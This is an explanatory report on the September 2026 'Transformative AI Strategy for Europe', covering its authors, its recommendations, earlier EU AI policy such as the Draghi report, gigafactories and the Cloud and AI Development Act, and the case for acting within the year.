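# The September 2026 warning that Europe must act on AI within the year

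## The warning of 14 September 2026: who gave it and what it says

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is a plan for how the European Union and its member countries should prepare for artificial intelligence far more powerful than today's. A group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published it online on 14 September 2026. They include Philippe Aghion, a French economist who won a Nobel prize in 2025, and Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician who used to be one of the most senior members of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

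*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* says on its opening page that Europeans, like everyone else, face the risk of cyber or biological attacks that AI makes easier, and of people losing control of AI systems altogether. Its specific concern for Europe is economic and political. Even if the world avoids those disasters and AI turns out mostly well, the paper says, the resulting wealth and leverage will collect outside Europe by default. The group warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, according to a report by the Austrian news agency APA, published by trend.at as *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The German public radio station Deutschlandfunk reported the warning the same day as a risk of falling behind for good, in *Ökonomen und Politiker warnen vor Abstieg Europas im internationalen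 Wettlauf* (2026). The head of the American company Anthropic had called for slower AI development that weekend.

### The basic terms

The authors use "transformative AI" to mean systems that alter the basic structures of society, such as the economy, science and geopolitics, much faster than any technology in history, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*, a Czech essay on the full text. This definition is based on effects rather than a test score or technical feature, so people could disagree for some time about whether transformative AI had arrived. Nič explains that the authors write their recommendations for the case in which it arrives before the end of the decade, and that they accept this is open to dispute.

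"Frontier AI" is easier to define. The authors mean "the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time". Under this definition, access to frontier AI has to be ongoing, because a government that bought the best system of 2026 and kept it would have an ordinary one fairly soon.

The plan centres on guaranteed access, an assurance that Europeans can use frontier AI even if a foreign government or company would prefer otherwise. Europe could get it by securing access to foreign systems or by building its own. The authors cover both routes but concentrate on the first, because they think a successful European frontier project would cost an enormous amount. In *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität*, a summary for IT managers in the German-speaking countries, manage it's editors summarised this as access before self-sufficiency.

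AI computing capacity is the data centre hardware that trains and runs AI systems. People in the field often measure it by the electrical power it draws, in gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web, that Europe runs about five percent of the world's capacity. The warning calls for 15 percent by 2030.

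### Who in Europe would have to act

No single European body holds all the powers needed to act on a warning like this one. The Commission proposes EU laws and runs EU programmes. For example, its draft Cloud and AI Development Act would create four tiers of sovereignty for cloud and AI services, with stricter demands for more sensitive public uses, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Only the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, can together pass such a law.

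The member states keep many powers. They raise taxes, choose their energy mix, look after national security and, through their national and local authorities, grant most building permits. If the Commission wanted data centres built quickly, it would still need approval from local planning offices.

The heads of state and government of the 27 EU countries rank above the ministers and meet as the European Council. They set the EU's general direction and, in practice, settle its long-term budget, a seven-year spending plan that needs the governments' unanimous agreement and the Parliament's consent. The next budget covers 2028 to 2034. In October, while it was being negotiated, a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists addressed The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) to these leaders, arguing that whatever this budget leaves out will not exist before 2035. That slightly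 overstates the case, since the governments revised the current budget halfway through its term, but a programme left out of the first negotiation is much harder to fund later.

### The people

Most of the names in the news come from the 14-member Senior Expert Council. Its convenor is Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the German government. The editorial lead is Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank that works on the risks and effects of AI. Nič credits these two with starting the project.

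Aghion shared the 2025 economics prize with Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr for research on how innovation drives long-term growth. He holds posts at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics, according to the German broadcaster DW. He is best known for his work on creative destruction, the process in which new products and firms replace old ones and the economy grows as a result. He told DW that "more than ever, AI will bring creative destruction", with some jobs disappearing and others appearing, and that the process can help people rise in society if governments manage it well. His expertise is in how a powerful technology affects an economy once it arrives. It is much weaker evidence on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030, which the computer scientists in the group are better placed to judge.

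Vestager ran EU competition policy for a decade and served as an executive vice-president of the Commission. As competition chief, she fined Google billions of euros. She knows from experience how slowly the EU can act and what powers it has over American companies.

The council's second economics laureate is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 prize for work on how institutions shape prosperity. Clemens Fuest of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, joins him, Schnitzer and Aghion as the fourth economist. The best known of the four AI and computing researchers is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The others are Marta Kwiatkowska, a professor of computing systems at Oxford, and Aleksander Mądry and Michiel Bakker, both of MIT. Leo Varadkar is a former prime minister of Ireland,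 Wolfgang Ischinger is from the Munich Security Conference, and Christoph Winter works on law and AI at Cambridge and at the Institute for Law & AI. The last member, Anton Osika, is from Lovable, a Swedish company whose product writes software from plain-language instructions.

Four of the 14 are listed with posts at North American universities.

### How they wrote it

Seven Research Leads did most of the drafting: Ben Bucknall (University of Oxford), Noemi Dreksler (GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance), Philip Fox (KIRA Center), Anton Leicht (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Conor McGlynn (Harvard Kennedy School), Milo Rignell (Institut Montaigne, a French think tank) and Frauke Stehr (Stifterverband, a German association that funds science and education). A wider group of Contributing Experts supported them. Council members read drafts, gave strategic advice and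 suggested ways to make the text more useful. Special Advisors, among them Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gave help that went beyond content.

It is therefore a little generous of trend.at to call Vestager and Schnitzer co-authors, but the description has some basis. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* says that the non-industry council members and the Research Leads together led on all questions of content. Privitera had the job of resolving their disagreements, and he takes final responsibility for the text.

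The authors worked on the text from May to September 2026 and included developments up to early September. That is quick for a plan that covers subjects from supply chains to robotics. They used generative AI to differing degrees for research support, checking facts and references, and consistency between chapters, and in some chapters also for literature searches and early drafting. They say they reviewed the output and that the analysis, arguments and recommendations are their own. Outsiders can't verify this from the finished text, but they can check the references, where careless use of such tools tends to show.

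A few people from industry, including Osika, also took part as advisers. The other contributors were free to ignore their comments, and the industry experts had no vote, no veto and no part in approving the text. This is a sensible precaution, because the plan would give AI companies a great deal of money and many building permits. It limits only formal power, since an adviser with a good argument can still change a draft.

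The authors state that the project received no funding, commissioning or editorial direction from any company, government or EU institution. This supports a claim of independence from companies and public authorities, but it does not rule out money from charitable foundations or private donors. The KIRA Center is partly funded by donations, though nothing here suggests a hidden sponsor. Nič found donations of just under 200,000 euros for the previous year in the German lobby register, which he took as a sign that the organisation is no great centre of power.

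### No consensus document

The strategy also states that it is "not a consensus document" and that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement of the whole. All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, so their universities, institutes and former offices have not endorsed it.

Sitting on the council therefore doesn't show that Acemoglu supports the data centre target or that Bengio supports a particular procurement rule. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI would add only modestly to productivity over the following decade. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that Europe should prepare for an outcome he considers unlikely. His membership is consistent with either. The note on drafting doesn't record who disagreed with what, so readers have to judge each recommendation on its merits.

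This approach has some merit. If 14 prominent people had to agree on every sentence, the result would probably be vague, and an editor with the last word can keep a proposal that two or three of them dislike. The drawback is that the group's prestige supports the general alarm much more firmly than it supports any single measure. This caveat doesn't apply to the statements that Aghion and Vestager gave in their own names.

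### "This year" and "one year"

The best-known phrase about the strategy comes from the headline of Stanciuc's article, not from the strategy itself. The headline reads that a Nobel laureate and a former commissioner "say Europe has one year to act on AI". The authors call for "urgent and far-reaching action beginning this year" on the opening page of their site. The German report similarly says that Europe must act decisively before the end of 2026.

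The two phrases set different deadlines and require different things by then. One year from 14 September 2026 runs to September 2027, while "this year" ended on 31 December, 108 days after publication. The authors want action to begin well before the headline's deadline, but their targets run to 2030. Readers of the headline might think that the chance to act ends in September 2027. The authors describe a window that closes a little further every month, so each delay does harm, but they name no day after which effort is pointless. The line under Stanciuc's headline is closer to their meaning because it describes the decisions as due this year.

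The difference matters to anyone judging the response later. A government that had done nothing by December 2026 would be late by the authors' standard but would still have nine months left by the headline's.

Stanciuc quotes Vestager as saying, "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers." She added that Europeans already live with the economic and social results of decisions made elsewhere, and that AI will speed this up. In trend.at's German version, she also says that governments across the EU either do not take AI seriously enough or are busy with other priorities. Stanciuc's summary sounds harsher because it leaves out "enough" and has governments not taking AI seriously.

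In trend.at, Aghion called it "essential" (*unerlässlich* in the German) that the whole Union increase its efforts tenfold. He said there was no question that AI would determine the course of everyone's future, in public services as well as in the companies where people work. He did not specify what "tenfold" refers to, so it is better read as a measure of urgency than as a figure. Neither of them mentioned a one-year period in these statements.

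### What the strategy contains

The text has two parts. Part A is for senior policymakers and interested general readers, and can be read on its own. It sets out the assumptions, the objectives for the Union and for national governments, and the recommendations. Part B is for the officials who would have to carry out the plan. It contains the details of implementation and longer studies of computing capacity and robotics.

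Three pillars organised the drafting: securing access to frontier AI, building economic strength, and safety. Across them trend.at counts more than 40 recommendations, for the member states and the Commission to take up. Five come first:

- Form an alliance of willing member states to secure supply chains.
- Bring leading AI expertise and technology into the EU's institutions.
- Make it easier to build AI data centres in Europe.
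- Harden critical infrastructure, such as power and communications, against threats from AI.
- Make Europe the world market leader in AI assurance, meaning products and services that test, check and secure AI systems.

Stanciuc describes these as things that "Brussels" should do first, but the Commission could do only some of them by itself. It can hire experts, propose faster permits and pay for some research on testing. The alliance depends on national governments, and much critical infrastructure belongs to companies and public bodies that answer to national regulators. An alliance of the willing has the practical advantage that a few countries can start without waiting for all 27 member states.

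The authors acknowledge leaving out several topics that they call important and urgent. They did not cover military AI, how to support AI adoption across the economy, or the distribution of the gains. They also left out AI's effects on the environment, on the information people receive, and on education and child safety, as well as how to keep AI development centred on people and what a healthy democracy would look like in such a world.

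Some of these gaps bear directly on the plan's own claims, though no group could cover everything in four months. The group warns about Europeans' security but leaves out the military. It also wants economic strength without addressing adoption, although a country can gain a lot from a technology invented elsewhere if its firms use it well. The gap on distribution is relevant to Aghion's point to DW that creative destruction helps people rise only when someone manages it properly. Launching the plan, Vestager spoke of AI transforming "our personal lives and relations, learning and jobs", but the plan mostly leaves those changes to others.

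## European AI policy before the warning, from 2024 to summer 2026

### The Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former president of the European Central Bank, presented a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had asked him to write. Much of EU economic policy since then, including AI policy, refers to it.

Draghi argued that Europe had grown more slowly than the United States for two decades mainly because its productivity had grown more slowly, and that digital technology explained most of the difference. Europe missed much of the gain from the internet and had few young companies large enough to lead in AI. High energy prices and dependence on other countries for security and key supplies made this worse. Euronews (2025) summarized his remedy a year later as less regulation, closer coordination among governments, fewer barriers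 inside the single market, more joint investment projects and deeper capital markets.

The best-known figure in Draghi's report is the extra investment that Europe needs, 750 to 800 billion euros a year, or between four and five percent of the EU's annual output. It covers clean energy and defence as well as digital technology, and Draghi expected private investors to supply most of it. He asked governments to borrow jointly for part of the public share. A year later the fiscally conservative countries still refused, according to Euronews.

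People who track the Draghi report disagree about how much of it the EU has carried out. The European Policy Innovation Council put the figure at 11 percent of 383 recommendations after one year (Nestoras, *The 11% that shook Brussels*, 2025). In June 2026, Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* put it at 30 percent. On 9 September 2026, five days before the strategy came out, the Joint European Disruptive Initiative put it at 26 percent (Vasques, *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, 2026).

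The 30 and 26 percent figures come from different counting methods, so the drop doesn't mean that the EU undid anything over the summer. Institut Montaigne split the report into 567 recommendations, counted national measures as well as European ones, gave credit for partial progress and weighted the results by complexity. A stricter method would give a lower figure from the same facts. In all three counts, most of the work remains undone.

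Draghi gave his own explanation in a speech in May 2026, saying that the leaders have enough ambition but that their agreements then pass through "committees that dilute and delay". Díez Catalán, in *The Draghi report, two years on*, an article for Spain's central bank, adds that progress has come where governments shared a sense of urgency, which is not always where reforms would do the most good or cost the least. If he is right, the alarming tone of the September strategy could help get reforms adopted.

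### The plans of 2025

The Commission took its first large step on AI in February 2025, when its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced AI gigafactories at a summit in Paris. These are very large AI data centres built with EU support. According to the Commission's *AI gigafactories* page, 20 billion euros "will be mobilised" for them. In Brussels, "mobilised" usually means that the total includes private money the Commission hopes to attract.

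In April 2025 the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and use of AI, and simpler rules. The plan built on the existing AI factories, a network of public supercomputers with support staff for start-ups and researchers. According to EU Reporter, the EU and participating countries had committed more than 2.6 billion euros to these factories and their smaller national outposts. The money paid for machines, but they are small compared with those of the leading American companies.

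The second plan, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), came out in October 2025 and dealt with the use of AI. It reported that only 13.5 percent of EU businesses used AI, and 12.6 percent of small and medium-sized ones. It asked firms and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which meant considering AI whenever they looked for a way to solve a problem. The Commission promised measures including AI-powered screening centres for cancer and heart disease, a competition to find drugs for conditions such as Alzheimer's, and support for AI-driven robots in factories. It set aside around one billion euros for the plan from existing programmes.

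The 13.5 percent figure is for 2024. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that the share had risen to 20 percent in 2025 among firms with at least ten employees. The October plan came too late to have caused this large one-year increase. The share is also a poor measure of how much these firms use AI, because a company that uses one AI tool in one office counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole production around the technology.

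The Apply AI Strategy's billion euros is a small sum for an economy with tens of millions of firms. But the plan covers a subject deliberately left out of the September 2026 strategy, and it contains more about what Europe plans to do about AI in hospitals or machine shops.

### The call for an AGI plan

Neither plan started from the possibility that AI might soon do most desk work. In December 2025, researchers at RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked the Commission to take this possibility seriously. Their report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and concludes that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

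To support this date range, the researchers gathered existing forecasts from expert surveys, prediction platforms and quantitative models, then checked whether anything was likely to stop progress soon. They estimated how fast the three inputs that drive progress had grown each year: about fivefold for computing power used in training, 3.6-fold for training data and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. They saw no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030.

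Negele and colleagues reviewed existing work rather than making a new forecast. They drew on about 300 sources, collected between July and November 2025, and describe their dates as one plausible scenario. Some of their examples of what AI could not yet do, such as running a small vending machine business reliably, quickly became outdated. But their argument that governments should have a plan for AGI requires only a fair chance that it will arrive within 15 years.

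Negele and colleagues write that European models lagged American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe hosted about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 percent in the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6 percent of the venture capital going into AI. Europe has some leverage, chiefly through ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this leverage freely.

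The researchers recommended only that the Commission president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" modelled on Draghi's. A leader with great political authority would produce it within months with a strong technical team, which would present its conclusions to the European Council. The researchers preferred a report to a list of measures because mistakes in either direction could have very serious consequences. Europe might spend heavily on the wrong projects too early, or fail to secure access to systems it turned out to need.

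The September strategy looks a lot like an unofficial version of that report. Both have prominent names behind them and were produced quickly, but the strategy goes further by recommending specific measures. It has no official mandate, so no institution has to respond to it.

Some of the same people were also involved in both documents. Michiel Bakker of MIT co-wrote the RAND Europe paper and sits on the strategy's Senior Expert Council. Anton Leicht and Philip Fox, two of the strategy's seven Research Leads, gave the RAND Europe team comments or other input, though according to the acknowledgements, the people thanked do not necessarily agree with the paper. This overlap makes the strategy weak as independent confirmation of the paper, but it is not improper, since few people in Europe work on the subject.

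### The tech sovereignty package of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the European Technological Sovereignty Package, its largest set of technology measures so far. It contains two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, and two policy plans, one on open source software and one on the energy use of digital technology. "Sovereignty" here means being able to rely on a technology without depending on the goodwill of a foreign supplier or government.

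The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) matters most for AI. It cites Draghi's call for more computing capacity in Europe and supports the Commission's case for a law with market figures. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70 percent.

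To increase supply, the act would give every member state six months to name at least one zone for fast data centre construction, and projects there would get their permits within 12 months, as Markeviciute (2026) explains in *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*. To steer demand, governments would assign each of their uses of cloud services to one of the act's four sovereignty tiers. A foreign-owned company could supply the service at the lowest two tiers, would need a rare exemption from the Commission at the third, and could not supply it at the fourth.

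CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, called the proposal discriminatory. The German software company Nextcloud complained that it should cover private firms too. Markeviciute is sceptical about the 12-month limit because permits are only one cause of delay. Few builders hold the necessary certifications, and even modest data centres sometimes take years to build.

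The bigger problem is how long the new rules could take to have an effect. *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that 18 to 24 months until final adoption would not be unusual, which would put adoption between December 2027 and June 2028. Choosing the zones would then take six months and permits up to a year, so a data centre that depended on the new rules might not have permission to build until 2029.

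The Commission wants the act to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, counting absolute capacity and data centres of every kind. The strategy's target is much more ambitious. It would triple Europe's share of world AI computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, while the rest of the world is also building.

The sums attached to the package include an additional 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036 and 100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly mobilisation targets. The Commission intends to use a smaller amount of public money to attract private investors, and much of that public money would come from an EU budget that governments have yet to agree.

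### Seven AI gigafactories

At the end of July 2026, almost 18 months after von der Leyen's announcement, the EU finally asked companies to bid for the gigafactories. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs the competition. It plans to choose up to seven projects in two sizes. The minimum sizes and the EU's contributions per project, as set out in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), are as follows:

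| | Medium (four projects) | Large (three projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 (at most) | €400 million | €800 million |

The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. EuroHPC expects the winners to install newer chips, so the actual number of chips in each building could be much lower. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the existing AI factories, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. All seven gigafactories together would start with the equivalent of at least 220,000, or roughly nine JUPITERs, and grow to at least 600,000.

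A consortium of companies would raise the money for construction, which EuroHPC JU estimates at four to five billion euros or more per gigafactory, and would also cover the running costs. Instead of paying for construction directly, the EU would join national governments in promising to buy a share of the computing time over several years. They would pass it on to researchers, public bodies and AI developers of their choice. A guaranteed customer makes it easier for the consortium to borrow. This is a sensible way to stretch public money, but it works only if the consortium can find enough paying customers for the remaining computing time.

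The headline figure is 30 billion euros, of which about 20 billion is private and five billion each would come from member states and the EU. But Bertuzzi reports in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* that the EU can commit only one billion under its current budget. The other four billion, for phase 2, depends on the next budget, so the firm EU money covers only the first row of chips in the table. A senior Commission official told Bertuzzi that the phase 2 amount was the Commission's "best estimate".

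Bertuzzi also reports the common criticisms that the Commission has repeatedly delayed the project while insisting that Europe must hurry, and that "sovereign" European data centres will run on foreign chips. The Commission has signed agreements with the American chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Officials reply that Europe wants to build its own capacity but also needs to do some AI now. That is a fair answer for the first generation of machines, since no European company makes a comparable chip in large numbers, but relying on American chips leaves Europe exposed if Washington restricts exports.

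The timetable has slipped again. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline for the large projects moved to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium projects to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to get the money through their national budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The plan at launch was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the first machines running within 18 months, around the middle of 2028. The large projects could still meet that schedule, but it now looks optimistic for the medium ones.

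### Two more warnings in July

The strategy was not the first warning that summer that time was short. In April 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable AI models, brought together an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, with members from AI companies, investors, universities, think tanks and governments. The findings appeared on 15 July in a document that draws on over 100 experts, and the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises them.

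The experts warned that the next one to two years "could be decisive" for Europe. They said computing infrastructure and the energy to power it were the most urgent priorities. They considered older or weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier AI, so Europe would have to work out what leverage it has to secure access to the best foreign systems. The Commission adds that the document does not reflect its official position. Some of the experts work for firms or funds that would gain from the investment they recommend, though this doesn't make them wrong about the shortage of computing power.

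The Commission's AI Office had published much of the strategy's central argument two months before the strategy appeared. The office's summary does not mention the alliance of willing member states or the bet on AI assurance, so these are more likely to be the strategy's own additions.

The other July warning, Europe2031, is a scenario told as a story by a group of AI researchers, think tank experts and investors. Chivers (2026) presents it in *Europe2031* for readers of the Austrian magazine News. The story follows Caroline Dubois, a fictional 28-year-old official in the Commission's trade department who has visited Silicon Valley and worries more about AI than her superiors do. The early chapters retell real events up to June 2026, and the later ones imagine what could happen up to March 2031.

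In the scenario, Europe gradually becomes dependent through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. Its leaders conclude from DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, that catching up will be cheap. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints people later that year, they decide that AI is a bubble. In 2027 Germany and France propose allowing only European AI for critical government tasks, but the policy backfires when a wave of AI-assisted ransomware arrives. The scenario describes the June package as too small and too late.

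A scenario like this can't show that any of these events is likely, since the events are invented and a scenario in which the European models hold up would be just as easy to write. It does show that buying European can conflict with being safe if the European product is worse, a point the official documents tend to avoid. The scenario, the RAND Europe paper and the September strategy all give Europe's share of AI computing capacity as five percent. All three may well rely on the same estimate, so their agreement shouldn't add much confidence in the figure.

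### Competitiveness and the public interest

Not everyone accepts that Europe's main problem is falling behind. In October 2024, a month after Draghi's report, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the big technology companies, published *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*. It objected that European governments were preparing to spend heavily on AI to become more competitive without first deciding what the public should get in return. It warned that much of the money could go to the large American companies that already dominate chips and cloud services, and called on governments to attach conditions to the spending and to ask whether Europeans needed ever larger AI systems.

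Draghi had in a way already replied in his report, arguing that without faster growth Europe would be unable to pay for its social model, its climate goals or its independence, so competitiveness serves the public interest in the long run. This is a strong argument for growth in general, but it doesn't settle whether subsidising a particular data centre leaves the public better off.

Since then the Commission appears to have moved further in the direction AI Now criticised. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in September that competitiveness comes first among the Commission's priorities, whether one counts announcements, proposals or adopted texts.

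The EU amended the AI Act, its main law on AI, through the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to its digital laws. The AI Act amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but people whom a screening system wrongly rejects have to wait longer for the law's protection. The amendments also added one new prohibition, on apps that make fake nude images of people.

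The gigafactory tender contains the most concrete answer to AI Now's worry about who benefits. EuroHPC JU reserves government-bought computing time for users who serve the public interest. A public body must also approve any major change in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose, and it will monitor who uses the facility. But the rules let large American cloud companies rent capacity as major customers and sell their own services from it. Those services may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site, although user screening still covers them. How much of each gigafactory serves Europe's public will depend a good deal on the contracts EuroHPC signs with the winning bidders.

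## Why the authors say action must begin in 2026

By September 2026 Europe had several AI plans and very few new machines. The strategy's authors think this slowness is itself a danger. Their case for starting within the year has five steps, though they don't number them:

1. AI is advancing fast.
2. By default, the wealth and leverage from it will collect outside Europe.
3. Europe faces the dangers of AI all the same.
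4. The remedies take years to work.
5. Delay therefore removes some of Europe's options for good.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* makes most of its case for starting in 2026 on its opening page, which says that "the window for action is closing further every month". Vestager explained the problem of slow remedies more clearly two weeks later, in an interview with the Danish business daily Børsen. She thinks the window will close in three to five years, as Madsen reported in *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm* (2026), and that this isn't long for a continent that has to build, develop and become a different kind of customer. The authors can therefore consistently hold that Europe must start in 2026 and that the window stays open until about 2030, because a remedy that takes four years would have to start now to be finished by then.

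However, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. Because the remedies are slow, starting late would delay their results. The loss would be permanent only if Europe were also unable to catch up afterwards, and that requires a separate argument.

### How fast AI is advancing

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

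AI improved even faster at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about five percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Neither score measures economic effect. Almost nobody earns a living by solving problems like those in FrontierMath. The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work, but it covers only projects that one freelancer can finish and deliver as files. Nearly three in five attempts still fall short, so a client has to check all of them.

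The American economy, where the effect would be expected first, doesn't yet show a jump in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The effect may be delayed, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. For now, the first premise is well supported on what AI can do, but the economic effect is still unproven.

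The authors' urgency is much easier to justify if transformative AI arrives by 2030 than if it arrives in 2038, when Europe will have had time for another full round of budget talks and several rounds of data centre construction. Negele and colleagues considered any date from 2030 to 2040, or even earlier, plausible for AGI.

Progress could also slow by agreement. The weekend before publication, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to trend.at. A real slowdown would give Europe more time, but the November test scores showed no sign of one.

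### Where the gains and the dangers go

The main evidence that the gains will go elsewhere is Europe's small share of AI computing capacity and venture capital. CFG, the think tank that worked with RAND Europe on the AGI paper, adds that energy costs significantly more in Europe than in the United States and that Europe loses much of its top AI talent to richer American companies. In *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache*, the consultancy Roland Berger expects the world's data centre capacity to quadruple by 2035, to as much as 340 gigawatts, and Europe's share to fall even with the new relief plans. This forecast covers data centres of all kinds, but it supports the claim that the gains will go elsewhere "by default".

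*Tomorrow's market today*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, compares the price of electricity in Europe with the revenue from using it to run AI chips. In 2025 a megawatt-hour cost about 95 dollars on Europe's wholesale markets. Using it to run the newest AI chips and renting them out at Amazon's list prices would have brought in about 8,540 dollars, roughly 90 times as much. That figure is revenue before costs, and most of the cost is in the chips, which come from American companies, so a data centre in Europe would keep only part of the money in Europe.

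The premise is weaker for wealth than for leverage. A European company that uses a foreign AI system to design better pumps keeps the profit on the pumps, and competition between AI suppliers leaves more of the gain with their customers. But low prices don't help a customer if the supplier refuses to sell or its government forbids the sale, which is why guaranteed access is central to the plan.

It is hard to dispute that Europe faces the dangers of AI whether or not it builds its own models, since a criminal could attack a hospital in Lyon with a model built elsewhere. But this premise supports only some of the recommendations. It is a good reason to harden hospitals and power grids quickly, but not to build a new data centre near Madrid, which wouldn't protect the hospital.

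### Grid connections, permits and laws

The longest wait for a new data centre is usually for electricity. Euronews reported in May 2026 that a grid connection takes seven to ten years on average in the industry's five traditional centres (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin), and 13 in the most congested places. Dublin has a de facto moratorium until 2028. The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025) gave the same waiting times eleven months earlier, so they are probably not new measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays* says Amazon's projects wait up to seven years.

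Other places are quicker. The Star's article describes the French grid as relatively unconstrained, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects new hubs in Spain and Finland, although most of the capacity that companies have announced is still for the old hubs. Builders have started to move elsewhere. Europe added roughly 700 megawatts of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and only 37 percent of it went to the five traditional centres, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported by The Next Web (2026) in August.

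Better rules could also shorten the queues. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, recommends flexible connection agreements, which let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to adjust its electricity use when the grid is under strain. Another reform gives priority to projects that already have land, money and permits. Tom's Hardware reports that Italy and Spain are discussing something similar, but that the existing queues will take years to clear.

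The draft Cloud and AI Development Act would limit permitting to 12 months in the special zones. Projects elsewhere that the Commission considers strategic would have an 18-month limit, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox explains. The act would also give priority grid connections to projects that meet sustainability criteria, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026).

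But an EU law is itself slow to take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, according to the timeline in CYS's *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a presentation on the website of the Cypriot standards body. Those rules took more than four years to go from proposal to application, and the postponed rules for high-risk AI will take more than six and a half.

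The amendments that postponed those rules took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when a deadline is close and the new law postpones it. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, and the procedure was still under way on 18 November. Arthur Cox expects adoption no earlier than 2027 or 2028. A law of this size can reasonably be expected to take two to four years from proposal to application.

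### Working back from 2030

Suppose a company wants a large new data centre to be running by 31 December 2030, the last day that could count towards the strategy's 15 percent target.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Building and installing the machines | 24 months | January 2029 |
| Getting permits | 12 months | January 2028 |
| Finding a site, raising money and preparing applications | 12 months | January 2027 |

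The permit time is the limit in the draft act, and the building and preparation times are round assumptions. If building took 18 months and preparation six months, the company could wait until January 2028 to decide. If permits took two years, it should have decided in January 2026.

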